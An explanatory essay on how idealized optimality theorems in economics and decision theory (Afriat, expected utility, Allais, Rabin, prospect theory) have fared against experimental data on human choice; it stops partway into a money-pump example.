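# How Well Idealized Optimality Theorems Have Predicted Real Behavior

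## What does an optimality theorem claim, and when does it predict anything?

An optimality theorem is a mathematical proof that, under stated assumptions, the best possible agent or procedure has a certain property. Economists have proved such theorems about shoppers, firms and traders, biologists about animals searching for food, and computer scientists about programs that learn from data. AI safety researchers use similar theorems to forecast how very capable AI systems will behave. Researchers have also observed real shoppers, animals and programs, so there is now a long record of predictions to compare with outcomes.

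An optimality theorem has the form "if these premises hold, this conclusion follows". A correct proof establishes only that conditional, and the proofs are rarely in dispute. Applying the theorem to an actual person, bird or program also requires evidence that the premises hold in that case.

### Three kinds of theorem

Suppose a bakery sells bread at a market price it cannot influence, and each further loaf costs more to make than the one before. If the bakery maximizes profit, it bakes until the last loaf costs as much to make as it sells for, because another loaf would add to profit before that point and lose money after it. This small optimality theorem describes what an ideal profit maximizer would do. Predicting that this bakery will stop at 400 loaves also requires evidence that the owner is after profit and knows what the 400th loaf costs.

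A representation theorem starts from behavior and shows that anyone whose choices obey certain axioms chooses as if maximizing some quantity. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) gives the general form, which is that behavior satisfies the axioms if and only if some objective rationalizes it. The economist Sydney Afriat proved a theorem of this kind about shopping in 1967. Suppose we have a record of what one shopper bought at various prices. When she buys bundle x on a day when she could have afforded bundle y, she reveals a preference for x over y, and such preferences can link into chains. The generalized axiom of revealed preference requires that if a chain leads from x to y, then on the day she bought y, x must have cost at least as much as she spent. Afriat's theorem is that a finite record obeys this axiom if and only if there is a utility function (a rule that gives each bundle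 a number, higher for more goods) under which every purchase scores at least as high as anything else she could have afforded that day.

The theorem doesn't establish whether the shopper thinks in terms of any utility function, or what she wants. Many utility functions fit the same record of choices, as Andrews notes, and a perfectly coherent chooser may have terrible goals. The axioms of expected utility lead to a similar result for gambles. Expected utility is the average of the values an agent puts on outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

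An impossibility theorem proves that no procedure can meet every condition on a list at once. Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting rules is the famous example in the social sciences, but map-making has a simpler one. No flat map of any part of the globe can show every distance at the same scale. On a sphere, the circle through all the points at distance r from the North Pole is shorter than 2πr. On flat paper it would be exactly 2πr, so the map must get some distance wrong. The proof does not give the size of the error. The circle 10 kilometres from the Pole is less than three centimetres shorter than the 63 kilometres it would be on flat paper, while the equator is more than a third shorter than its flat equivalent. Only measurement can show whether the failure that an impossibility theorem guarantees is large enough to matter.

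### From a theorem to a prediction

An auxiliary assumption is a claim that someone must add to a theorem to get a testable prediction from it. A single lottery shows how much these assumptions matter. In a 2003 experiment in Zurich, 179 students considered a lottery that paid 20 Swiss francs with a probability of 95% and otherwise nothing. Each student named a certainty equivalent, the sure sum he or she would accept in place of the lottery. The average was 15.16 francs.

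We can't predict the price from the assumption that the students maximize expected utility unless we also specify their utility for money. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, uses a standard form in which z francs have a utility of z^α, with α between 0.01 and 1. A lower α means a stronger dislike of risk. The lottery has a utility of 0.95 × 20^α, so the predicted price, which is the sure sum with the same utility, is 20 × 0.95^(1/α) francs. With α at 0.7, the average of the values that Einsiedler takes from earlier research, the price is 18.59 francs. It is 19 francs with α at 1 and 12 centimes with α at 0.01, so expected utility in this form is compatible with any price between those two.

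An α of about 0.185 reproduces the observed average. But the same α must apply to every other lottery, and for an even chance of 20 francs or nothing it gives a price of only 47 centimes.

The calculation also makes assumptions that are easier to overlook. It treats the students as if they attached utility only to the francs in the experiment and ignored the rest of their wealth, and it uses one α for all 179 of them. When the prediction fails, the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the failure alone doesn't show which. A defender of the theory can always blame an auxiliary assumption, so a test is stronger evidence when the researcher fixed those assumptions before looking at the choices.

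### Friedman's "as if" defence

The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that the premises need not be true of the agent at all. Friedman's essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics" is still the most cited and most controversial piece of writing on method in twentieth-century economics, according to *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, a later volume of studies with the same title. On its usual reading, the only test of a theory is whether its predictions are accurate enough for the purpose in hand. (Hoyningen-Huene (2017), in *Revisiting Friedman's F53*, argues that economists have seriously misread the essay and that several statements in it conflict with the usual readings.)

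Friedman began with the formula for a fall in a vacuum, which predicts almost exactly how a ball drops from a roof but not how a feather does. Air presses on both at about 15 pounds per square inch, so measuring the pressure cannot show whether the formula works. That requires comparing predicted and actual falls. The essay then turns to a tree, whose leaves lie roughly where they would if each leaf sought as much sunlight as its neighbours allowed. Leaves don't seek anything, but the hypothesis correctly predicts thicker foliage on the sunny side. Similarly, a bakery may produce as if it compared marginal cost with price, even if the baker has never heard of marginal cost.

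The best-known example is Friedman's expert billiard player, who plays as if he worked out the angles by formula. In the passage, which Evonomics reprints, Friedman does not suppose that players calculate. He trusts the formula because players who could not reach essentially the same result would not be experts. Much of this argument depends on the word "expert", which already assumes success at the table. The formula therefore reliably predicts an expert's shots but predicts a novice's poorly. Friedman made a similar argument about firms, in which competition is supposed to remove those that stray far from maximum profit.

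The main objection is that a formula may have matched past behavior only because some other process happened to produce the same results, in which case there is no reason to expect a match once that process runs under different conditions. Suppose someone builds a wall on the sunny side of Friedman's tree. If the leaves sought light and could move at once, as the hypothesis allows, they would rearrange themselves the same day. Real foliage changes only as fast as the tree grows, and a botanist who knows this can predict the delay. *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2021) gives an economic example, in which someone wants to predict the effect of a sales tax from data where firms made all the price changes. Shoppers may accept a price increase imposed by the government more or less readily than one imposed by a firm, and the old data cannot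 show which.

Friedman's partial answer was to treat the list of circumstances in which a formula works as part of the hypothesis, to be extended with experience. Fudenberg and colleagues also point out that extrapolating to a new policy requires an untested hypothesis, with or without an economic theory. But without knowing the mechanism, researchers can extend the list only by trial. The "as if" defence is therefore strong where conditions resemble those in which the theory has already succeeded, and weak where nobody has yet observed the behavior.

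### Predictive completeness

Even a theorist who accepts Friedman's standard needs some way to tell how good a set of predictions is. The size of the errors is not enough, because some of the variation in human behavior may be beyond any theory that works from the same information. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore define completeness as the share of the achievable reduction in error that a model attains:

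completeness = (naive error − model error) / (naive error − irreducible error)

The naive error is the error of a crude rule of thumb, and the irreducible error is the lowest that any rule could reach from the same information. A model's predictive completeness is 0 if it does no better than the rule of thumb, and 1 if only the irreducible error remains. This measure is unrelated to the completeness axiom of decision theory, which says that an agent can compare any two options.

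They applied the measure to 8,906 certainty equivalents from the Zurich students, who priced 50 lotteries, half over gains and half over losses. Each rule used only the two prizes and their probabilities, and they scored it by its mean squared error on answers held back from the fitting. The naive rule, which priced each lottery at its expected value, had an error of 103.81. To estimate the irreducible error, they predicted each price as the average for the same lottery in the rest of the data, which left an error of 65.58. Most of that error comes from disagreement among the students, which no rule that gives one price per lottery can remove.

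The model under test was cumulative prospect theory, the leading rival to expected utility, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. In this theory people value gains and losses separately and give distorted weights to probabilities. With the parameter values that Fudenberg and colleagues estimated, the 95% chance in the 20-franc lottery counts as only about 80%, and the predicted price is 15.06 francs, against the observed 15.16. Over all 50 lotteries the error was 68.43, so the calculation runs:

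(103.81 − 68.43) / (103.81 − 65.58) = 35.38 / 38.23 ≈ 0.925

The paper reports this as 92%. The typical miss, the square root of the raw error, is about 8.3 francs, and even the best possible rule misses by about 8.1. The raw error alone would have given a much worse impression.

In another test, the same researchers asked people to make up strings of eight coin flips that would pass as random. The best psychological model they tried reduced the error in predicting the last flip from 0.25 to 0.2492. The irreducible error was 0.2441, so the model achieved 14% of the possible reduction.

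A completeness score depends on the information a rule can use and on the baseline. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted the students into three groups by their answers to a few of the lotteries, the irreducible error fell to 55.45, because a rule could now use group membership. Einsiedler changed the baseline to the midpoint between the two prizes and kept only the 25 lotteries over gains. Einsiedler also scored each theory with parameters from three different sources, which directly measures how much the auxiliary assumptions contribute.

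| Theory | Parameters picked at random from the allowed range | Parameters from earlier research | Parameters fitted to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | −0.209 | 0.521 | 0.616 |
| Disappointment aversion | −0.827 | 0.020 | 0.626 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | −0.495 | 0.641 | 0.972 |

Disappointment aversion is a theory in which people give extra weight to outcomes worse than the sure sum they would have accepted. A negative score means the midpoint would have been a better guess. Expected utility has the same mathematical form across its row, but its predictions go from worse than guessing the midpoint to moderately good as its parameter values improve. Almost all the success of disappointment aversion comes from fitting. The lottery's expected value, which has no parameter to adjust, scores 0.493, so choosing α improves expected utility's score rather little. The middle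 column slightly overstates how well expected utility and prospect theory predict, because the survey of earlier estimates behind it includes the Zurich experiment itself.

### Restrictiveness

A model can also score high just by being flexible. One that allowed every conceivable way of pricing lotteries would reach a completeness of 1 on any data, so its score would be no evidence about people.

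Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, measure this danger by fitting models to randomly generated behavior. A model's restrictiveness is its average error at its best fit to that behavior, divided by the baseline's average error on the same behavior. A model that can fit anything scores 0, and one that fits random behavior no better than the baseline scores 1. For the 25 lotteries over gains, they generated 1,000 sets of prices, requiring each price to lie between the lottery's prizes and a plainly better lottery to have a higher price.

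Prospect theory, with three adjustable parameters, had a restrictiveness of 0.28, which means it removed about 72% of the baseline's error on randomly generated behavior. Its completeness on the students' real answers to these lotteries was 95%, and only the excess over 72% reflects a fit specific to people. Disappointment aversion had a restrictiveness of 0.47, so it removed about 53% of the error on random behavior, but its completeness on the students' answers was only 27%. This suggests that people show the patterns it rules out.

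Experiments on games that the players had never seen produced a more impressive combination. One single-parameter model assumes that each player responds, with some error, to an opponent who picks moves at random. Its restrictiveness was 0.97 and its completeness 73%, so it fit people's actual play fairly well even though it could fit almost no other pattern of play.

Counting parameters cannot replace the measurement. The same three-parameter prospect theory scores 0.28 on lotteries with two outcomes, 0.57 on a set with three, and 0.83 on a set with six. The parameter values that researchers expect also matter. Einsiedler found that when each theory comes with the values from earlier research, prospect theory rules out about as much as disappointment aversion does and predicts far better.

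### The consistency index

Completeness is a suitable measure for a theory that predicts a price or an action, but Afriat's theorem only classifies a record of purchases as consistent or inconsistent. A rich record of real purchases will rarely be fully consistent, so Afriat proposed a measure of how far a record falls short, the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, describe it as by far the most widely used index of its kind.

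The index ignores close calls. For a fraction e between 0 and 1, a purchase x counts as preferred to y only if y would have cost no more than e times what the shopper spent on x. At e = 1 this is the ordinary test. As e falls, fewer comparisons count, so fewer forbidden loops remain. The CCEI is the highest e at which the record passes (strictly, the upper limit of such values).

Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, gives an example with two goods and two budgets of 1 each.

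| | Price of good A | Price of good B | Bundle bought | Cost of that bundle | Cost of the other day's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.4 of A, 0.8 of B | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Day 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1 of A, none of B | 1.00 | 0.80 |

On day 1 the shopper could have bought the day 2 bundle for half of what she spent, and on day 2 she could have bought the day 1 bundle for 80% of what she spent. Her choices imply that she prefers each bundle to the other, so no utility function fits both days. The day 2 comparison stops counting once e drops below 0.8, which removes the contradiction, so the CCEI is 0.8.

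In many empirical papers, this score would be taken to mean that the shopper wastes 20% of her income. Echenique objects that she could have bought the same two bundles on the opposite days for 1.30 instead of 2.00, a saving of 35%, so the index does not measure waste in any ordinary sense. Polisson and Quah defend a more careful claim, which Echenique accepts, that there is some utility function for which she could never have saved more than about 20% on any one day and been as well off. The index can also rank people oddly. In another of Echenique's examples, one shopper follows a single set of tastes in nine periods out of ten while another alternates between two sets, and both score 0.8.

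A high score means little if the shopper could not have failed on the budgets offered. When one budget lies wholly inside another, no pair of choices that spends all the money can violate the axiom, so anyone who faces only such budgets scores 1. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang cite experiments that address this problem with the same logic as restrictiveness, by comparing real subjects' scores with those of randomly generated choices from the same budgets.

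## Do people choose as expected utility theory says?

Afriat's theorem covers purchases whose results the shopper knows in advance. A theory of choices between gambles needs further axioms, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern supplied in the 1940s. Their theorem is the foundation of expected utility theory, and researchers have tested it on people more thoroughly than almost any other theorem about choice.

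### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. L ≽ M means that an agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M, and L ≻ M means that the agent strictly prefers L. The mixture pL + (1 − p)N gives the agent lottery L with probability p and lottery N otherwise. The theorem has four axioms.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
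| Completeness | The agent can compare any two lotteries | L ≽ M or M ≽ L |
| Transitivity | Preferences do not run in circles | If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N |
| Continuity | Nothing is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it decides the matter | If L ≻ M ≻ N, some p and q between 0 and 1 give pL + (1 − p)N ≻ M ≻ qL + (1 − q)N |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery does not change which one the agent prefers | For any p above 0, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N |

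An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent likes L at least as much as M exactly when

Σ pᵢu(xᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢu(xᵢ)

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of outcome xᵢ under L and M. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, like a temperature scale.

The proof constructs u from the agent's own choices. By continuity, every outcome x is exactly as good to the agent as some gamble between the best and worst possible outcomes, and u(x) is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. By independence, we can replace each outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble. The lottery then reduces to a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes, in which the chance of the best is Σ pᵢu(xᵢ). The agent prefers whichever lottery has the larger chance.

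Economists usually also assume that people prefer more money to less. An expected-utility maximizer with this preference will always prefer a lottery to one it dominates. One lottery dominates another if, for every sum of money, it gives at least as high a chance of winning that sum or more, and for at least one sum it gives a higher chance.

### The Allais paradox

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices in which many people violate the independence axiom. In the usual dollar version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the table gives the prize under each option.

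| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 1B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 2A | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| 2B | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Offered 1A or 1B, many people take the certain million. Offered 2A or 2B, many of the same people go for the five million.

Let M be a sure $1 million, Z a sure nothing, and Q a lottery with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. The four options are then mixtures:

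1A = 0.11M + 0.89M  and  1B = 0.11Q + 0.89M

2A = 0.11M + 0.89Z  and  2B = 0.11Q + 0.89Z

Options 1A and 1B share an 89% chance of a million, and options 2A and 2B share an 89% chance of nothing. By independence, these shared chances don't affect preferences, so a person prefers 1A to 1B if and only if she prefers M to Q, and the same condition holds for preferring 2A to 2B. Anyone who picks 1A and 2B would therefore have to prefer both M to Q and Q to M. In utilities, with prizes in millions, choosing 1A requires 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0), and choosing 2B requires the reverse inequality.

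No utility function satisfies both, whatever its shape. In the Zurich lottery, by contrast, changing α could always make the theory fit a single price.

Allais had a different purpose from most of the experimenters who followed. *The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019) shows that he used the choices to argue against the axioms as standards for how a rational person should choose. Leonard Savage, who had extended expected utility to cases with unknown probabilities, met Allais in 1952. According to *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025), Savage first made choices that contradicted one of his own axioms, then on reflection called them a mistake and corrected them.

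### How common is the Allais pattern?

Experimenters often use a simpler version with two prizes. The first choice is between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000. The second divides both probabilities by four, so the choice is between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. An expected-utility maximizer who takes the sure 3,000 must also take the 25% chance, because dividing both expected utilities by four does not change which is larger. When Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky put these choices to 95 people in the 1970s, 80% took the sure 3,000, but 65% took the 20% chance of 4,000. Economists call this pattern the common ratio effect.

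One way to save the independence axiom is to describe the outcomes differently. Someone who turns down a sure 3,000 and wins nothing knows what she gave up, while someone who takes a 20% chance and loses would probably have lost with the 25% chance too. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) proves that the choices people usually make can obey independence if an "outcome" includes what the person would have received from the other option. The theory then loses some of its content, since a richer description of outcomes permits more patterns of choice.

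A more damaging worry is that noise may produce the pattern. Suppose a person obeys expected utility but adds a random error to her estimate of each option. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so errors decide the second choice more often. With a common (logistic) form of error, if she chose the sure 3,000 in 80% of trials, she would choose the 25% chance of 3,000 in only about 59%. An experimenter who compared the two rates would report that she violates independence, even though her underlying preferences satisfy it.

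McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid this bias by asking 900 people for valuations instead of choices, and found no systematic Allais-type preference. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that under the same models of noise almost any average valuation is compatible with expected utility, so the valuations can't show whether people follow it. They propose a stricter test on choices, which counts a violation only when the majority choice flips between the two problems, because noise of the kind described above can reduce a share of 80% to 59% but not to below half.

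A survey of 143 studies found evidence consistent with the common ratio effect in 78% of them. On the stricter test, which Kahneman and Tversky's result easily passes, 41% show the effect and 7% show the reverse. But when Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied the test to McGranaghan and colleagues' data, the effect and its reverse each appeared in 10% of cases. Experimenters had historically chosen prizes and probabilities from a narrow range where the effect is strong, and McGranaghan and colleagues went outside that range.

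Many people violate independence, but mainly in certain kinds of choices. Another review, of 81 experiments, called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding" that appears mostly with small probabilities or large hypothetical payoffs. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) mapped choices over many more combinations of prizes and probabilities and found regularities that no prominent alternative to expected utility can explain.

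### Rabin's calibration theorem

Economists had long explained caution about risk with diminishing marginal utility, the idea that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. In 2000 Matthew Rabin proved that this can't explain caution about small bets, because it would then imply absurd caution about large ones.

Suppose a woman would refuse a 50-50 chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth. We can set the utility of the last $100 she owns at one unit.

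Her refusal implies that the next $110 would be worth less than one unit to her. If she already had that $110 she would still refuse the bet, so the following $110 must be worth less than the last $100 she would then own, which is at most 10/11 of a unit. Every further $110 is worth less than 10/11 of the one before it. All the money she could ever gain is therefore worth less than

1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11 units.

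Losses grow in the other direction. The last $100 she owns is worth one unit, and the $100 below it is worth at least as much. If she were $200 poorer she would still refuse the bet, so the last $100 she would then own must be worth more than the $110 just above it, which is worth at least 1.1 units. The same reasoning applies at each further step of $200. Losing $1,000 therefore costs her more than

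2 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.21 + 1.331 + 1.4641) ≈ 12.2 units.

She must refuse a bet with an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, even a billion dollars. Hardly anyone would refuse that bet, though many people would turn down the small one.

The result assumes that she refuses the small bet over a wide range of wealth and that her utility depends on her total wealth. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require neither. The result does not apply to someone who attaches utility to the gains and losses of each bet separately. Most experimenters apply the theory this way, as in the Zurich calculation with z^α. But someone with such a utility function evaluates the same final wealth differently depending on how she reached it, which the traditional economic version of the theory does not allow.

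### Prospect theory as a rival

Kahneman and Tversky designed prospect theory to account for choices like Allais's, and it also escapes the difficulty that Rabin later identified. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) sets out the formulas side by side. Expected utility gives a lottery the value Σ pᵢu(xᵢ), and prospect theory gives it

V = Σ π(pᵢ)v(xᵢ)

where v is the value of a gain or loss and π is the weighting function for probabilities.

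If losses weigh twice as much as gains, a person refuses to risk $100 for $110 but happily risks $1,000 for an even chance of $3,000, so Rabin's difficulty disappears. The weighting function deals with Allais. With v(0) = 0, the usual choices require

[1 − π(0.89)]v(1) > π(0.10)v(5) > π(0.11)v(1)

which is possible as long as π(0.89) + π(0.11) is less than 1. In other words, a sure thing must weigh more than two uncertain halves of it do together. Under expected utility π(p) is simply p, the two weights add up to exactly 1, and the inequality fails.

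The original 1979 version of prospect theory allowed people to choose dominated lotteries. Partly for that reason, Tversky and Kahneman replaced it with cumulative prospect theory, which rules out such choices. Nearly all the well-known alternatives to expected utility likewise relax independence but keep dominance and the ordering axioms (completeness and transitivity).

### Predicting ten thousand choices

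A theory can fail on a few carefully designed problems and still predict most choices well. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest test of this, with 9,831 problems, each a choice between two gambles. Earlier influential studies had used a few dozen.

The researchers trained a neural network to find whatever utility function made the expected-utility formula predict choices best. For prospect theory, they let a network find the weighting function too. They also trained an unconstrained network that could combine all the prizes and probabilities in any way. They tested every model on problems held back from training, and measured accuracy as the share of those problems on which the model correctly predicted which gamble most people chose.

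| Model | What the model can adjust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | The utility function | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | The utility function and the weighting of probabilities | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Two utility functions and two weighting functions, blended according to both gambles | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | Anything | 84.81% |

The best possible version of expected utility is only 3.4 percentage points behind a model with no theory in it, and prospect theory closes less than a third of that gap. But this accuracy measure is forgiving, since it counts a prediction of 55% as fully correct when the true share is 95%. The differences are clearer on squared error. The largest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on what the other gamble offered, which expected utility and prospect theory both forbid. People seem to compare gambles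 with each other as well as valuing each one separately.

Some of that improvement may come from how the data were gathered. Peterson and colleagues recruited online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) compared these workers' choices with those of 446 people in Israeli laboratories. They trained one network on each dataset and tested it on the other. The network trained on the laboratory data had a mean squared error of 0.0053 on new laboratory problems and 0.0277 on the online ones, about five times as high. The network trained on the much larger online dataset also did worse on the laboratory data than on the online data.

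Dominance accounted for much of the difference. Consider these two gambles from the paper:

| Gamble | $12 | $14 | $90 | $96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5% | – | 90% |
| B | 10% | – | 5% | 85% |

Gamble A gives at least as good a chance as gamble B of reaching each of the four sums, so nobody who likes money has a reason to pick B. In 95% of the laboratory problems of this sort, people chose the better gamble 84% to 100% of the time. Online, the range was 62% to 97%. Thomas and colleagues closed more than half of the gap between the two datasets by adding to the laboratory network the assumption that 27.6% of the online workers guessed at random and the rest chose with some extra noise.

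Random guessing moves every split closer to half and half but seldom changes which gamble most people choose, so it probably has little effect on the 81.41% for expected utility. The advantage of the more flexible models is less certain, because part of what they learned may be how often online workers stop paying attention. Peterson and colleagues found that dominated gambles were among the problems where prospect theory did worst, and their mixture model has a separate component that assigns a fixed probability to choosing a dominated gamble.

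Prediction competitions offer a check on theories of choice, because the organizers publish the test problems only after the entries are in. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes one with 210 training problems and 60 test problems. The strongest simple model was BEAST, short for "best estimate and sampling tools". It starts from each gamble's expected value, then adds the average of a few imagined draws and some random noise. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) lists the four tendencies these draws produce: avoiding immediate regret, maximizing the worst outcome, maximizing the chance of a gain over a loss, and treating all outcomes as equally likely.

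The winner, later named BEAST-GB, was a machine-learning algorithm that used BEAST's predictions and the psychological ideas behind them as inputs. Plonsky and colleagues express a model's accuracy as the number of people one would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model does. The winner scored 23.7, a purely behavioral model based heavily on BEAST scored 22.7, and the only entry with no behavioral theory scored 15.2.

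They also compared BEAST with older theories on 48 test problems with known probabilities and no feedback, the setting those theories were designed for.

| Model | Mean squared error | People one would have to observe |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.0100 | 15.2 |
| Cumulative prospect theory with noise | 0.0198 | 7.2 |
| Cumulative prospect theory without noise | 0.1406 | 1.0 |

BEAST's predictions of the share of people choosing a gamble were typically off by 10 percentage points, and noisy prospect theory's by 14. Expected utility with the same kind of utility function is a special case of prospect theory, so it cannot fit the training problems better, although a simpler model sometimes predicts new problems better. The bottom row also matters for expected utility, because it shows that a theory does very badly if it predicts that everyone will pick the gamble with the higher value. Real groups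 are rarely unanimous, so such a theory does badly however good its values are.

The final version of *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025) reports that BEAST-GB also predicted two large datasets more accurately than dozens of behavioral models and than neural networks with extensive training data. *Beyond analytic bounds* (Agassi and Plonsky, 2024) notes that a large 2022 study ranked a variant of cumulative prospect theory first, but that study left out models that need simulation to make a prediction, including BEAST.

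### Testing all the axioms together

An Allais experiment tests only independence, on the assumption that ordering and dominance hold. Dembo and colleagues designed an experiment that could detect violations of any of the three. In each of 50 rounds, 168 undergraduates at two Californian universities divided a budget among three assets, whose prices changed from round to round. Exactly one asset, with each equally likely, would pay one token per unit, and the other two would pay nothing. At the end, the computer picked one round at random to pay for real.

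Violations of dominance are easy to recognize when probabilities are equal. In a simpler case, two assets are equally likely to pay off and have prices of 1 and 2. A subject who buys one unit of the cheaper asset and two of the more expensive one spends 5. Buying two units of the cheaper asset and one of the more expensive one would give her the same chances of the same payoffs for 4, and she could spend the remaining 1 to increase them. Any purchase that includes less of a cheaper asset than of a more expensive one is a mistake of this type, whatever the subject's attitude to risk.

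The researchers gave each subject three scores on the CCEI's 0-to-1 consistency scale. The first measures how closely the 50 choices fit any utility function, the second how closely they fit one that respects dominance, and the third how closely they fit expected utility. Each requirement includes the one before, so no score can be higher than the one before it.

| Requirement | Subjects scoring exactly 1 | Subjects scoring above 0.95 |
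|---|---|---|
| Some utility function | 16.1% | 63.1% |
| Some utility function that respects dominance | 0% | 28.0% |
| Expected utility | 0% | 16.1% |

At the 0.95 threshold, 72% of the subjects failed on ordering and dominance, before independence was tested. Only 12% passed on ordering and dominance but failed on expected utility, so the more basic axioms accounted for six times as many failures. The average scores show the same pattern. The dominance score averaged 0.875, a shortfall of 0.125, and adding the requirement of expected utility lowered the average by only 0.023. The dominance shortfall was larger than this further drop for 85.1% of the subjects.

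This is a problem for most alternatives to expected utility, including cumulative prospect theory. They relax independence but keep ordering and dominance, so none of them can score higher than the dominance score. Regret theory and similar models, which allow cyclic preferences, do not solve the problem either. Every subject whose choices contained a cycle also directly contradicted herself between two rounds at least once, choosing x in one round when she could have afforded y, and y in the other when x would have cost less than she spent. A complete preference cannot produce that contradiction, even if it is intransitive.

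The experiment can detect violations of independence. When Dembo and colleagues simulated 1,000 subjects who respected dominance perfectly and otherwise chose at random, only about a fifth scored above 0.9 on expected utility. With two assets instead of three, more than 80% did. Real subjects also came closer to expected utility than simulated ones with the same dominance score, which suggests that the theory captures something about how people choose beyond their dislike of dominated options.

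The experiment may understate how much people violate independence, for two reasons. First, the initial shortfall includes all mouse slips and lapses of attention, which the design attributes to ordering and dominance because it tests those axioms before independence. Second, every asset had a probability of one third, so no subject faced a choice like Allais's between a certainty and a 1% risk of nothing. Dembo and colleagues suggest that the Allais evidence comes largely from the small probabilities and hypothetical payoffs that their experiment lacked. The two bodies of evidence are compatible if people distort extreme probabilities and make careless errors in all kinds of choices.

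Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analyzed a companion experiment that changed only what the subjects knew. The 154 subjects knew that one asset had a probability of one third, but not how the other two shared the remaining two thirds. Daniel Ellsberg had argued in 1961 that people dislike such unknown probabilities. The subjects were about as consistent with expected utility as those who knew the probabilities, but other theories improved on it more than they did when the probabilities were known. Under expected utility, 28.6% of subjects scored above 0.9. The share rose to 50.0% when each subject was scored on the better of two alternatives: one with an aversion to unknown probabilities, and one that keeps equal probabilities but relaxes independence.

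### Average choices and individual choosers

Expected utility correctly predicts about four in five majority choices, but none of Dembo and colleagues' 168 subjects fitted it exactly. Averaging explains much of the difference. Suppose each of 100 people has a 65% chance of choosing the gamble with the higher expected utility, because choices are noisy. The theory will be wrong about an individual choice 35% of the time but right about the majority more than 99% of the time. By contrast, a subject's worst contradictions lower her consistency score, and 50 rounds give her many chances to contradict herself.

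The same difference appears within the online experiment. In Thomas and colleagues' tests, Peterson's unconstrained network predicted the share of a group choosing a gamble with an error of about 0.12. When Peterson and colleagues adjusted their mixture model to individual participants, its typical error was about 0.24, compared with 0.25 for prospect theory. Much of that error is unavoidable, because one person's few choices vary a lot by chance.

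How the theory compares with its rivals also depends on which lotteries the researcher picks. In the Zurich experiment, which included chances as high as 95%, fitted prospect theory had a much higher predictive completeness than expected utility. In the three-asset experiment, every chance was one in three. A separate analysis of that experiment, which Dembo and colleagues cite, used a different utility function for each subject and found an average completeness of 85.1% for expected utility and 85.2% for its rivals. For choices with moderate probabilities, more complicated theories add little, at least the kinds economists have proposed so far.

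Even there, the theory predicts an individual's choices only after estimating that person's utility function, and these functions differ enormously. One of the 168 students bought nearly equal amounts of all three assets whatever they cost, as an extremely cautious person would. Another put almost everything into the cheapest asset, which maximizes the average payoff. A third spent roughly the same sum on each, which fits a logarithmic utility function. All three students' choices were close to what expected utility theory allows, but a forecast based on any one of them would have been badly wrong about the other two.

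## Do experience and competition make choices more coherent?

The subjects in these experiments mostly faced unfamiliar gambles, and nobody took advantage of their mistakes. Defenders of the axioms often reply that outside the laboratory, an agent that violates the axioms loses money, so it either learns to choose consistently or loses what it has to someone else. Similarly, in biology, organisms with wasteful habits leave fewer offspring. If this reply is right, an optimality theorem may fail for beginners and still predict experienced agents well, much as Friedman's formula fits only expert billiard players.

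### The money pump

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent, that leaves it with a sure loss. Suppose a woman prefers a red mug to a blue one, a blue mug to a green one, and a green mug to a red one. She starts with the red mug and will pay $1 for any swap to a mug she prefers.

| Trade | She gives up | She receives | Total paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red mug and $1 | Green mug | $1 |
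| 2 | Green mug and $1 | Blue mug | $2 |
| 3 | Blue mug and $1 | Red mug | $3 |

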